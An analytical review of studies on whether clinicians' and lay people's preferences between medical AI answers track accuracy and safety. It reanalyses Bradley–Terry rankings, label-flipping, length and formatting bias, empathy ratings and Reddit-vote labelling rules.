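Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, tested Med-PaLM 2, then Google's newest medical model, on 1,066 health questions of the kind members of the public ask. Physicians compared its answers with answers other physicians had written, without knowing which was which. They answered nine questions about each pair and could call a tie on any of them. Four of the nine are enough to show the pattern:

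| Which answer... | Med-PaLM 2's | The physician's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects medical consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| is more likely to cause harm? | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |

The model did better on every question except the last. Its answers were also much longer, with a median of 794 characters for Med-PaLM 2 and 338 for the physicians on a smaller set of 140 questions. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model. The table is consistent with this, since a longer answer leaves less out but has more room for things that don't belong.

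Physicians also scored answers to the 140 questions one at a time, and the model had no clear advantage in those scores. They judged 95.5% of its answers and 97.1% of the physicians' answers to have a low likelihood of harm. This is consistent with the 44.5% in the table, because physicians comparing two answers are asked which is riskier even when both risks are tiny. A physician's answer could therefore lose the comparison on harm and still be safe.

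### Choices and scores on MOOVE

MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is a platform where clinicians choose between models' answers and score them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26,804 choices made there by more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. For each choice, a clinician saw two answers to a clinical question, without the models' names, and picked the one they judged better. The 9,236 questions covered 76 specialties and ranged from one-line queries to full case descriptions.

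The scores run from −2 to +2. An answer gets +2 for strong performance, +1 if it is generally good with minor issues, and 0 if it is mixed or its adequacy depends on context. A score of −1 means notable issues, such as content that could mislead or a missing key constraint, and −2 means a severe failure that is dangerous or materially misleading. Elhassan and colleagues focus on harmlessness and accuracy, which they take to include agreement with current guidelines, and they count any score of −1 or below as a failure.

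They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, which gave each language model a preference score, and set it beside the failure rates:

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
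| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma (27 billion) | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 Meditron (70 billion) | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
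| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their main example compares two models at the top of the preference ranking. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the most preferred, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7.2%. A hospital that chose its model by preference alone would miss this difference. They add that longer answers won more often, and that clinicians' choices followed an answer's presentation slightly more closely than its accuracy and harmlessness.

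The example is weaker than it sounds because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had fewer failures, ranks second, only 0.09 behind GPT-OSS. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead means clinicians would pick GPT-OSS over Gemini about 52% of the time, which is hardly a preference. Plain Llama 3.3 supports the argument better, since it failed on harmlessness in just 6.8% of ratings, yet the scores imply that it would lose to GPT-OSS 79% of the time.

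### A correlation near zero

One of the paper's charts plots the models' preference ranking against their harmlessness failures and gives a correlation of −0.61, or −0.64 by ranks. The figures in the table above give a correlation of −0.06 between preference score and harmlessness failure rate, whether calculated ordinarily or by ranks. The chart's values are about ten times as large, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point.

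A correlation of −0.61 between score and failure rate would mean that the preferred models failed considerably less often, the opposite of what the paper argues. (If the chart numbers the models from 1 for the most preferred, −0.61 would mean that they failed more often, but the table doesn't support that either.) The corrected figure is near zero, as one would expect if preference and safety were unrelated, so it fits the paper's thesis better than the printed one. With only 12 models, though, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5.

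A larger problem is that the models didn't answer the same questions. Specialties picked the models relevant to their work, and five models also had to interpret images such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). All five failed on accuracy in more than a quarter of ratings, while none of the other seven exceeded 18.4%. Harmlessness failures also varied by specialty, from 0% in general surgery (on only 41 answers) to 31.2% in pathology. Differences that large could produce the gap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash even if the two models were equally safe. Leaving out the five models that interpreted images moves the correlation with harmlessness failures to +0.22, which is still indistinguishable from zero with only seven models.

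Elhassan and colleagues state that their table is not a fair comparison of models. The same unfairness undermines the comparison between preference and failure rates. Clinicians choose between two answers to the same question, so a hard question is harder for both models, and a model can still win most of its comparisons on hard cases. But its failure rate rises as it receives more of them. A safe, well-liked model that received mostly pathology questions could therefore have a high failure rate and be mistaken for evidence that clinicians prefer unsafe answers.

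### The same clinician, the same pair

Comparing each clinician's choice with her own scores for the two answers avoids this problem, since the question is then the same on both sides. The study does this for 5,168 comparisons that had all the necessary data, a little under a fifth of the total. It reports two rates. The contradiction rate is how often the clinician gave the chosen answer a *lower* score than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate is how often she gave it a score that was *no higher*, so it counts ties as well as contradictions. Subtracting one from the other gives the ties:

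| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower (contradiction) | No higher (non-informativeness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 39.0% |

The paper emphasizes the last column and concludes that 39% to 46% of votes carry "no positive safety signal". In most of those votes, the clinician had scored the two answers as equally harmless. Even a clinician who cared only about harmlessness would have had a non-informativeness rate of 42.0%, because she scored the two answers equally in that share of pairs and had to choose for some other reason. For example, if both answers about paracetamol give the right interval and are equally safe, she can reasonably pick the clearer one.

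When the scores did differ, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. These rates are high for a signal that the paper's title calls a poor proxy, and they are better evidence about preference labels than the ranking of models is. They are also consistent with the near-zero correlation, given how unevenly the questions were spread.

Clinicians' choices may track accuracy and safety somewhat less closely than their own scores suggest. A clinician who has settled on a favourite answer may score it generously on everything, including safety, and this "halo effect" would make choices and scores agree even if style had determined both. A clinician's own scores also don't establish which answer is correct. If she wrongly believes that three hours is long enough between doses, she will choose the wrong answer and give it full marks for accuracy.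 Scores from a second clinician who hadn't seen the first one's choice would be a stronger test.

Choices and scores don't always agree this well. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared written case assessments by AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic system, with those of the doctors who had written the cases, without knowing the source of either. AMIE scored higher on all five criteria, often by a wide margin. 82.3% of its assessments proposed appropriate treatments, compared with 54.0% of the doctors', yet the raters chose AMIE's assessment only 52.7% of the time. Consultants, the most senior group, chose it in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%. The consultants may have noticed faults that the criteria didn't cover, or they may have disliked the way AMIE writes. Either way, a developer would train a different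 model on residents' labels than on consultants' labels.

### What predicts a choice

To find out what else clinicians responded to, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the differences between the two answers. They sorted the differences into three groups and fitted a separate logistic regression to each. The "true safety signal" consists of the clinician's scores for accuracy and harmlessness. The "surface signal" consists of the answer's length and the clinician's scores for clarity and completeness. The "behavioral signal" records whether an answer refused to help or referred the user elsewhere. McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$ measures how well each group predicts the choices:

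$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the actual choices under the fitted regression, and $\ell_0$ is their log-likelihood if every choice were a coin toss. Guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column below converts each value to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the regression assigned to the answers clinicians chose.

| Features used | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Typical probability for the chosen answer |
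|---|---|---|
| Refusal and referral | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper converts these values into shares, 51.6% for surface features and 48.3% for safety, by dividing each by the sum of the three groups. This makes sense only if the groups explain different choices, and they overlap heavily. Their separate values add up to 1.139, but together they reach only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the pseudo-$R^2$ by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.14. Either group could account for the remaining 0.41, which is more than half of what the full regression explains. When a clinician finds an answer accurate and harmless, she usually also finds it clear and complete, so a regression can't show which of these qualities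 led her to choose it.

"Surface" is also an odd name for completeness. An answer about paracetamol that leaves out the daily limit is unsafe because it is incomplete. On MOOVE's scale, omitting a key constraint is grounds for a failing score, and Singhal and colleagues had physicians judge omissions as a clinical fault. Only length is clearly a surface feature, and the paper gives no separate result for it. If completeness counted as a medical quality, the medical group might well come out ahead.

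Surface features had the larger share in all six specialties with at least 100 comparisons, from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology. The overall figure is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual group of doctors, but the same overlap affects every specialty.

The value for refusals and referrals is near zero because only a few per cent of answers contained either, so they could hardly affect the total however clinicians felt about them. The value is therefore weak evidence of whether clinicians mark down a model for not guessing.

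### Do clinicians prefer longer answers?

If clinicians favor longer answers for their length, collecting more labels won't correct that bias. The MOOVE study found that winning answers were longer than losing ones. Among short answers, the more preferred models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but among long answers the correlation was 0.01. This would be expected if clinicians missed more mistakes in long answers, although a correlation across a dozen models is fragile. In the same analysis, the rate of harmlessness failures was 22.6% for short answers and 49.7% for long ones. Both rates are higher than any model's rate in the paper's main table, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile.

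MedArena, a site where clinicians put their own questions to two unnamed language models, provides a better test because it recorded several features of style. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 preferences in *MedArena*. Preferred answers were clearly longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that predicted each choice from the two language models' general quality and from the differences between their answers in length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. Length no longer had a significant effect, but bold text did. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival would win about 65% of the time if the two were otherwise equal. Lists slightly reduced an answer's chance of being preferred.

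This doesn't fully rule out an effect of length. If one model always writes long answers and clinicians prefer it for that reason, the analysis attributes its wins to the model's general quality. Longer answers also tend to have more formatting, so the two effects are hard to separate. The effect of bold text is a clearer reason for caution, because bolding adds no medical content, though it may help a busy doctor find the important line.

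The clinicians' explanations suggest that they judged content as well as presentation. They gave a reason for 153 of the 1,571 preferences. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and fewer concerned presentation. Some of the clinicians who wanted detail may have wanted facts that a shorter answer left out. One clinician complained that an answer was "a bit unwieldy" and asked for a brief one.

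Asking about accuracy on its own does not remove the pattern. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare answers to questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The physicians judged accuracy, clinical usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness separately. The table gives each system's wins minus its losses, in percentage points, when its answer was the longer or the shorter of the two:

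| System | Accuracy, when longer | Accuracy, when shorter | Completeness, when longer | Completeness, when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | +16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | +18.4 | −37.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | +29.2 | −41.4 |

Longer answers can be expected to be more complete, but adding text doesn't make the rest of an answer more accurate, so the shift in accuracy ratings is more suspicious. Part of the shift comes from which systems were compared. GPT-5.5 had the worst accuracy ratings and wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, so when another system's answer was longer, it was often being compared with GPT-5.5. This can't explain why GPT-5.5's own accuracy result improved from −23.2 when its answer was shorter to +2.1 when it was longer. But GPT-5.5 seldom wrote the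 longer answer, so the second figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −14 and +19.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, though the researchers had no affiliation with the company. Only 1.2% of the doctors contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence's lead over the other systems matters less here than the effect of length, which appears for all four systems. The physicians agreed with each other modestly. Their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-point scale about three-quarters of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.09 for ease of checking and between 0.23 and 0.38 for every other quality.

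Replacing the physicians with language models would not remove the preference for longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models judge answers to the same set of clinical questions and adjusted for which system wrote each answer. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking.

Doctors behave differently when they have to send the answer to a patient. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors could edit model-written answers to patients' questions and changed 34 of 144. They made 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and 14 additions, and often edited to remove unnecessary detail. Some complained that AI answers were usually too long. So a doctor who picks the longer of two answers may still think it is too long.

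In these studies, clinicians chose longer answers more often than shorter ones, and formatting had some influence of its own. We don't know how much of the advantage of longer answers is due to useful information, because none of the studies gave clinicians a short and a long version of the same advice.

### Flipping labels that contradict safety scores

Elhassan and colleagues propose a "safety-adjusted" ranking. They flip the label when a clinician chose one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. Given the contradiction rates, this changes between 4.0% and 6.1% of the labels that come with full scores. They report that several more cautious models move up in the ranking as a result.

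Elhassan and colleagues used the adjusted labels only to rank models, not to train them. Adjusting labels is still relevant to training, because clinicians' judgements on MOOVE already help to build models. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 expert evaluations from its part of the project to align and assess a 70-billion-parameter medical model. EPFL, the Swiss university where Elhassan and colleagues work, also involves clinicians in MOOVE to evaluate and improve its Meditron models.

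Repairing even 5% of labels could be worthwhile for DPO, since a wrong label has the most influence on a model that has otherwise learned the right pattern. But the flipping rule has a flaw that would matter more in training than in a ranking. Suppose a clinician scores the kind answer about paracetamol higher for harmlessness, because it warns about cold remedies, and the curt answer higher for accuracy, because it has the right interval. The rule flips her label whichever answer she chose, on grounds of accuracy if she chose the kind one and harmlessness if she chose the curt one, so it always reverses her judgement about which mattered more.

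The rule also treats all differences alike. It flips a label when the chosen answer scored +1 and the other +2, although both are good and the clinician may have had a sound reason for her choice. It keeps the label when the chosen answer scored −1 and the other −2, so the model learns to prefer an answer that the clinician marked as a failure. It also leaves the labels of tied pairs unchanged, although ties make up about 40% of pairs on each criterion and are where style can most influence the choice.

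A developer with such scores should not train on unedited pairs in which the chosen answer failed on harmlessness or accuracy, even with the label reversed. A clinician could first correct the chosen answer, as the LLaMA-Clinic labellers did with their notes, so that the kind answer keeps its warning about cold remedies and gives the right interval. Reversing the label is easier to defend when the two answers differ on safety by two points or more. Pairs that tie on safety can still teach the model to write clearly, but a developer who wants to avoid rewarding length could choose pairs with answers of about equal length.

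Another option is to collect a separate label for each quality from the start. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models on medical images, Ding, Zhang and colleagues had three general practitioners pick the better of two answers on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness and three other dimensions. None of the six was harm. Separate labels let the developer decide how much each quality should count. But the physicians' accuracy ratings of longer answers suggest that a judge's opinion of one quality can affect her label for another. Scoring every answer on several criteria also takes far more of a clinician's time than making one overall choice.

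## Doctors and lay people judging the same answers

Several studies have had physicians and chatbot users judge the same answers, and in the largest of them the two groups agreed only somewhat more often than they would by chance. Their agreement matters because physician labels are expensive, while users label answers for free each time they click on the one they prefer. If users mostly chose what a physician would have chosen, developers would have little reason to pay physicians.

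### Physicians relabel users' choices

For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 103,575 questions with paired answers from public collections of preference labels. Some came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Others came from HelpSteer3-Preference, in which annotators compared answers to other people's questions to chatbots. GPT-5.1 classified 7,034 of the questions as medical, and three physicians then relabelled each pair.

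All three physicians chose the same answer in 55.2% of the answer pairs and split two to one in the rest. In a split, only one of the three possible pairings of physicians agrees, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average (0.552 + 0.448/3). Each physician matched the original user's label only 60% to 64% of the time.

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.40 between two physicians and about 0.24 between a physician and a user. The paper reports slightly higher kappas between physicians, from 0.42 to 0.51, which would make sense if they could also call a tie. It compares these kappas with the rates at which users matched physicians, 0.60 to 0.64, which are not corrected for chance. Readers could wrongly conclude from this that physicians agreed more with users than with each other.

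### What a 62% match implies

If the physicians' majority is always right, a 62% match means 38% of the users' labels are wrong. Users would do equally well if they recognised the better answer in 24% of pairs and guessed at random on the other 76%.

This is probably too harsh on the users, because physicians make mistakes too. On average, each physician went against the majority in about 15% of pairs. Suppose that every pair has one better answer, that a physician picks it with probability $a$ and a user with probability $b$, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

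$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.70,\qquad ab+(1-a)(1-b)=0.62$$

The first equation gives $a \approx 0.82$ and the second gives $b \approx 0.69$. Under these assumptions, users are wrong 31% of the time, a single physician 18% and the majority of three physicians 9%. If physicians share a bias, such as a liking for bold text or long answers, the calculation will overstate their accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. But users clicking in a hurry could produce the same numbers, and random errors do much less harm in training than a shared bias. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to check whether users and physicians disagreed more often on certain kinds of question. The paper gives no such breakdown, although Lyu and colleagues later sorted the questions by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the task, which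 ranged from emergency triage to insurance paperwork and translation. The 62% figure therefore combines questions that a physician can judge much better than a user, such as whether chest pain needs an ambulance, with questions where a physician has no such advantage, such as which translation reads better.

The paper also doesn't explain how the team recruited its 111 physicians. They came from many specialties, most often surgery and internal medicine, and included attending and chief physicians. The team paid them $24 an hour for 632 hours, or about five and a half minutes per question. If that total covers the three labels as well as the checking described below, each physician spent roughly a minute on each task, which is enough time to form an impression of two answers but not to look up a dose.

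### From labels to rubrics and principles

Lyu and colleagues next tried to identify the reasons for the physicians' choices. For each question, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 items based on the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them. The two agreed on three-quarters of the rubrics in the first round and on the rest within three rounds. For the paracetamol question, an item might be "tells the patient to leave at least four hours between doses", which the kind answer would fail.

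The team grouped similar rubric items and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles. Each principle applies to a particular level of urgency or uncertainty, kind of user or type of task. For example, when only a physical examination or a test could settle a serious question, the answer should make this clear and avoid a firm diagnosis. GPT-5.1 then turned the relevant principles into rubrics for 16,872 questions that no physician had seen.

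The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Another model checked each answer against its rubric to set the reward. The main test was HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, each with a scoring rubric. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a separate set of clinical questions.

| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
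|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Rubrics corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

All four sets of rubrics raised the HealthBench scores, by a wide margin on the hard questions. Compared with using the uncorrected drafts, using the rubrics corrected by physicians raised the score by 1.7 points on the hard questions and 4.1 on the whole test, but lowered the safety score by 3.6. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained on the largest set, went from 15.0 to 33.4 on the hard questions, slightly above the 31.6 scored by OpenAI's o3, a widely used model in 2025.

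The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of physician labels over user labels. Even the uncorrected drafts relied on the physicians' majority choice, and Lyu and colleagues didn't train any model on rubrics drafted from the users' labels. This control would have been fairly easy to add, because the data already included the user labels. GPT-5.1 could have drafted a second set of rubrics from them, and the team could have repeated the training with nothing else changed.

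The difference could have turned out small. GPT-5.1 has a good deal of medical knowledge and was already instructed to focus on safety, factuality, uncertainty, completeness and clarity, so it might write much the same rubric whichever answer it was told was better. The drafts also raised the small model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, from 15.0 to 34.9, so the model partly learned to write better answers in general.

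### Trust in inaccurate answers

ClinAlign can't show whether users overlook medical errors or just want something different from an answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* by having physicians grade the answers first. (NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) The team took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated each GPT-3 answer as accurate with "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these ratings, the team classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

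The study had 300 lay participants in three experiments. The first hundred tried to guess whether a doctor or a model had written each answer and did about as well as a coin toss. The second hundred, of whom 96 passed the screening, rated answers without knowing the source:

| Lay rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
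| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' on these qualities. Their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. The last hundred participants were told, at random, that a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help had written the answers. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones.

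One of the printed examples shows why a lay reader might struggle to judge the answers. A patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer is that surgery may help but "this is not guaranteed". That sounds careful, and a reader who didn't already know the cause would find nothing in it to suggest a problem.

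Some of the answers labeled "low accuracy" may have been better than the label suggests. An answer with three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" got this label, though no physician had called it wrong. The four physicians also knew that a model had written the answers, which may have made them grade more harshly. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source scored AI answers below doctors' answers, while the scores from physicians who didn't know it showed no significant difference.

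Lay people rated the high-accuracy answers slightly above the low-accuracy ones on every quality in the table. If the answer with the higher trust rating won each comparison, a high-accuracy answer would beat a low-accuracy one only about 56% of the time. This is a rough estimate from the ratings' averages and spread, because the two groups of answers were to different questions.

A small comparison of newer models points in the same direction. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 posts from r/AskDocs. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm, while the lay raters gave all three models similarly good marks. But the lay raters were asked only about trustworthiness, ease of understanding and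 how readily they could act on the advice, not about accuracy. The physicians also found almost no invented facts in any of the answers, so there were few gross errors for a lay reader to miss.

### Clarity

A defender of lay labels could reply that nobody expects patients to check doses, but that patients should judge clarity and empathy, whatever doctors think, because they are the ones who have to understand the answer and who need the sympathy.

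Patients are largely the right judges of an answer's clarity, because they know better than their doctors whether they found it readable. The two groups can disagree. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) describes a small study in which 17 rheumatology patients found a chatbot's answers about as readable as physicians' answers, while four rheumatologists found them less readable.

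Lay readers also dislike curt replies. For *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 59 messages that patients had sent to clinicians at Stanford. Thirty lay people rated their satisfaction with AI replies at 3.96 out of 5 and with the clinicians' replies at 3.05. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. Satisfaction rose with length for the clinicians' replies but not for the AI's, so these readers seem to have wanted enough explanation rather than as much text as possible.

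Kim and colleagues also report that lay people's satisfaction didn't always match clinicians' ratings of quality and empathy. Lay people were most satisfied with the AI's answers to cardiology questions, while clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because lay satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error.

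Rewarding a model for clarity alone could still remove some medical content from its answers. In the comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. This is plausible, since qualifications and exceptions take effort to read. But with five physician ratings, three lay ratings and three models, there are 45 possible correlations of this kind, and about two would look significant by chance. The notable correlation for Gemini was more encouraging, as lay people tended to place more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate.

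People in these studies said whether an answer was easy to understand, but did not have to show what they had understood. They could easily understand the words "Three hours is fine", for example. A better test of clarity would be to ask the reader when she can take her next two tablets and compare her reply with the intended advice.

### Empathy

Most studies suggest that clinicians and lay people agree on which replies are more empathetic. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025) reviewed 15 studies, 13 of which found significantly higher empathy ratings for AI, but the raters were standing in for the actual patients. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) found a similar advantage for AI among patients, clinicians and third parties.

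Ruben and colleagues compared clinicians' and lay people's ratings fairly directly, using answers to 65 questions from r/AskDocs. Three clinicians had already rated these answers for an earlier study by Ayers and colleagues and found ChatGPT more empathetic than the physicians on the forum. The new raters were 1,454 people recruited online, who imagined being the patient. They also found ChatGPT more empathetic, rating it 3.25 out of 5 and the physicians 2.60.

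Patients with cancer did not. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, took 4,257 written consultations between patients and oncologists in China and had GPT-4 reply to the same messages. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 patients under treatment for cancer rated both sets of replies, which the team presented in random order. The table gives the share that each panel rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy:

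| Type of message | Panel | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Deciding on treatment | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Deciding on treatment | Patients | 70% | 17% |

A model tuned on the empathy ratings would move towards GPT-4's manner if oncologists supplied them and towards the physicians' if patients did. The patients favoured the physicians only slightly on explanations but by a wide margin on requests for help with a treatment decision. A reply that listed the options in warm language may have struck an oncologist as kind and a patient as a refusal to commit. Ruben and colleagues cite research that fits this explanation, in which lay people tended to define empathy by the quality of the whole relationship and physicians focused more on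 their own emotional experience.

The study by Bai and colleagues had an unusual result and involved a heavy workload. Two of the oncologists first rated all 8,514 replies independently, in a study that lasted two months, so they can't have spent long on each one. But the patients in the study had cancer themselves and had exchanged messages like these with their own oncologists, so they are better judges of what such a patient wants than healthy people recruited online.

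Lay judgements of empathy are harder to separate from judgements of everything else. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, ratings of trust and of the quality of the information followed the same pattern as empathy, although the participants had no obvious way to check the information. The patients with cancer, by contrast, found only 51% of GPT-4's replies about treatment decisions at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the physicians', while the oncologists judged 97% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of the physicians' fully accurate. Shekar and colleagues worry that lay people trust inaccurate answers, but these patients distrusted mostly accurate ones, so trust was a poor guide to accuracy in both cases.

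Lay people can also miss faults in how a reply offers sympathy. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied emotional support instead of medical advice, using GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit users who were upset or wanted guidance. The model wrote one version of the replies with no assigned role, one as a friend and one as a therapist. Both roles made it more comforting, but the friend more often endorsed the user's account of who was to blame, while the therapist more often offered another way to see the situation. Lay raters found the versions about equally helpful, and a majority vote among them caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified.

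Endorsing a user's view isn't always wrong, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether it harmed anyone. But a patient who is sure that her medicine is poisoning her may feel equally comforted by a reply that agrees with her and one that gently disagrees. A clinician would have to judge whether the reply was good for her, because a developer can learn from her label only whether she felt heard.

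Developers could therefore have clinicians first reject answers with errors, dangerous omissions or harmful reassurance, then have patients choose the clearest and kindest of the rest. Patients' preference for a warm tone could then do little damage, because clinicians would already have rejected answers with errors such as the wrong interval between doses. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (2026) reports a favourable case in which rheumatologists rated a set of answers as medically correct and the answers also came across as empathetic and trustworthy.

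None of these lay judges were forum voters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared two answers to their own questions, and participants in the other studies rated answers chosen by the researchers. People on r/AskDocs choose which replies to read and whether to vote, and some of them are doctors. Physicians' agreement with forum votes could therefore be higher or lower than the 62% match between physicians and users.

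## Training on forum votes

Forum votes cost a developer almost nothing to collect, because people on r/AskDocs have already asked the questions, written the replies and voted on them. But a reply's vote total depends on how many people saw it as well as on what they thought of it, so the developer needs a rule for turning totals into preference labels.

### The timestamp rule

One such rule comes from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford built from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to law. On Reddit, a reply's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early replies tend to score higher simply because more people see them. If the earlier of two replies has the higher score, exposure alone might explain it, so SHP makes no pair. If the later reply has the higher score, it has overtaken the other in less time,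 and SHP takes it as the chosen answer. (One line of the dataset's documentation states the rule backwards, but the introduction and the data fields both make the chosen reply the later one.)

Suppose the woman with flu posts her question about paracetamol on r/AskDocs shortly before nine and gets three replies:

| Reply | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Curt: leave at least four hours | 9:00 | 35 |
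| Kind: sympathy, a list of warning signs, and "three hours is fine" | 9:30 | 75 |
| Full: the four-hour interval, the daily limit and the reasons for both | 13:00 | 50 |

Three replies make three possible pairs, and two of them qualify:

| Pair | Reply with the higher score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Curt and kind | The later one | Kind chosen, curt rejected |
| Curt and full | The later one | Full chosen, curt rejected |
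| Kind and full | The earlier one | None |

The label that favours the full reply is good, but the label that favours the kind reply rewards the wrong interval. The rule does prevent a second mistake, because a developer going by score alone would also have chosen the kind reply over the full one, even though the kind reply had three and a half more hours to collect votes. But the rule leaves that pair unlabelled, and a correct label for it would have been the most useful of the three.

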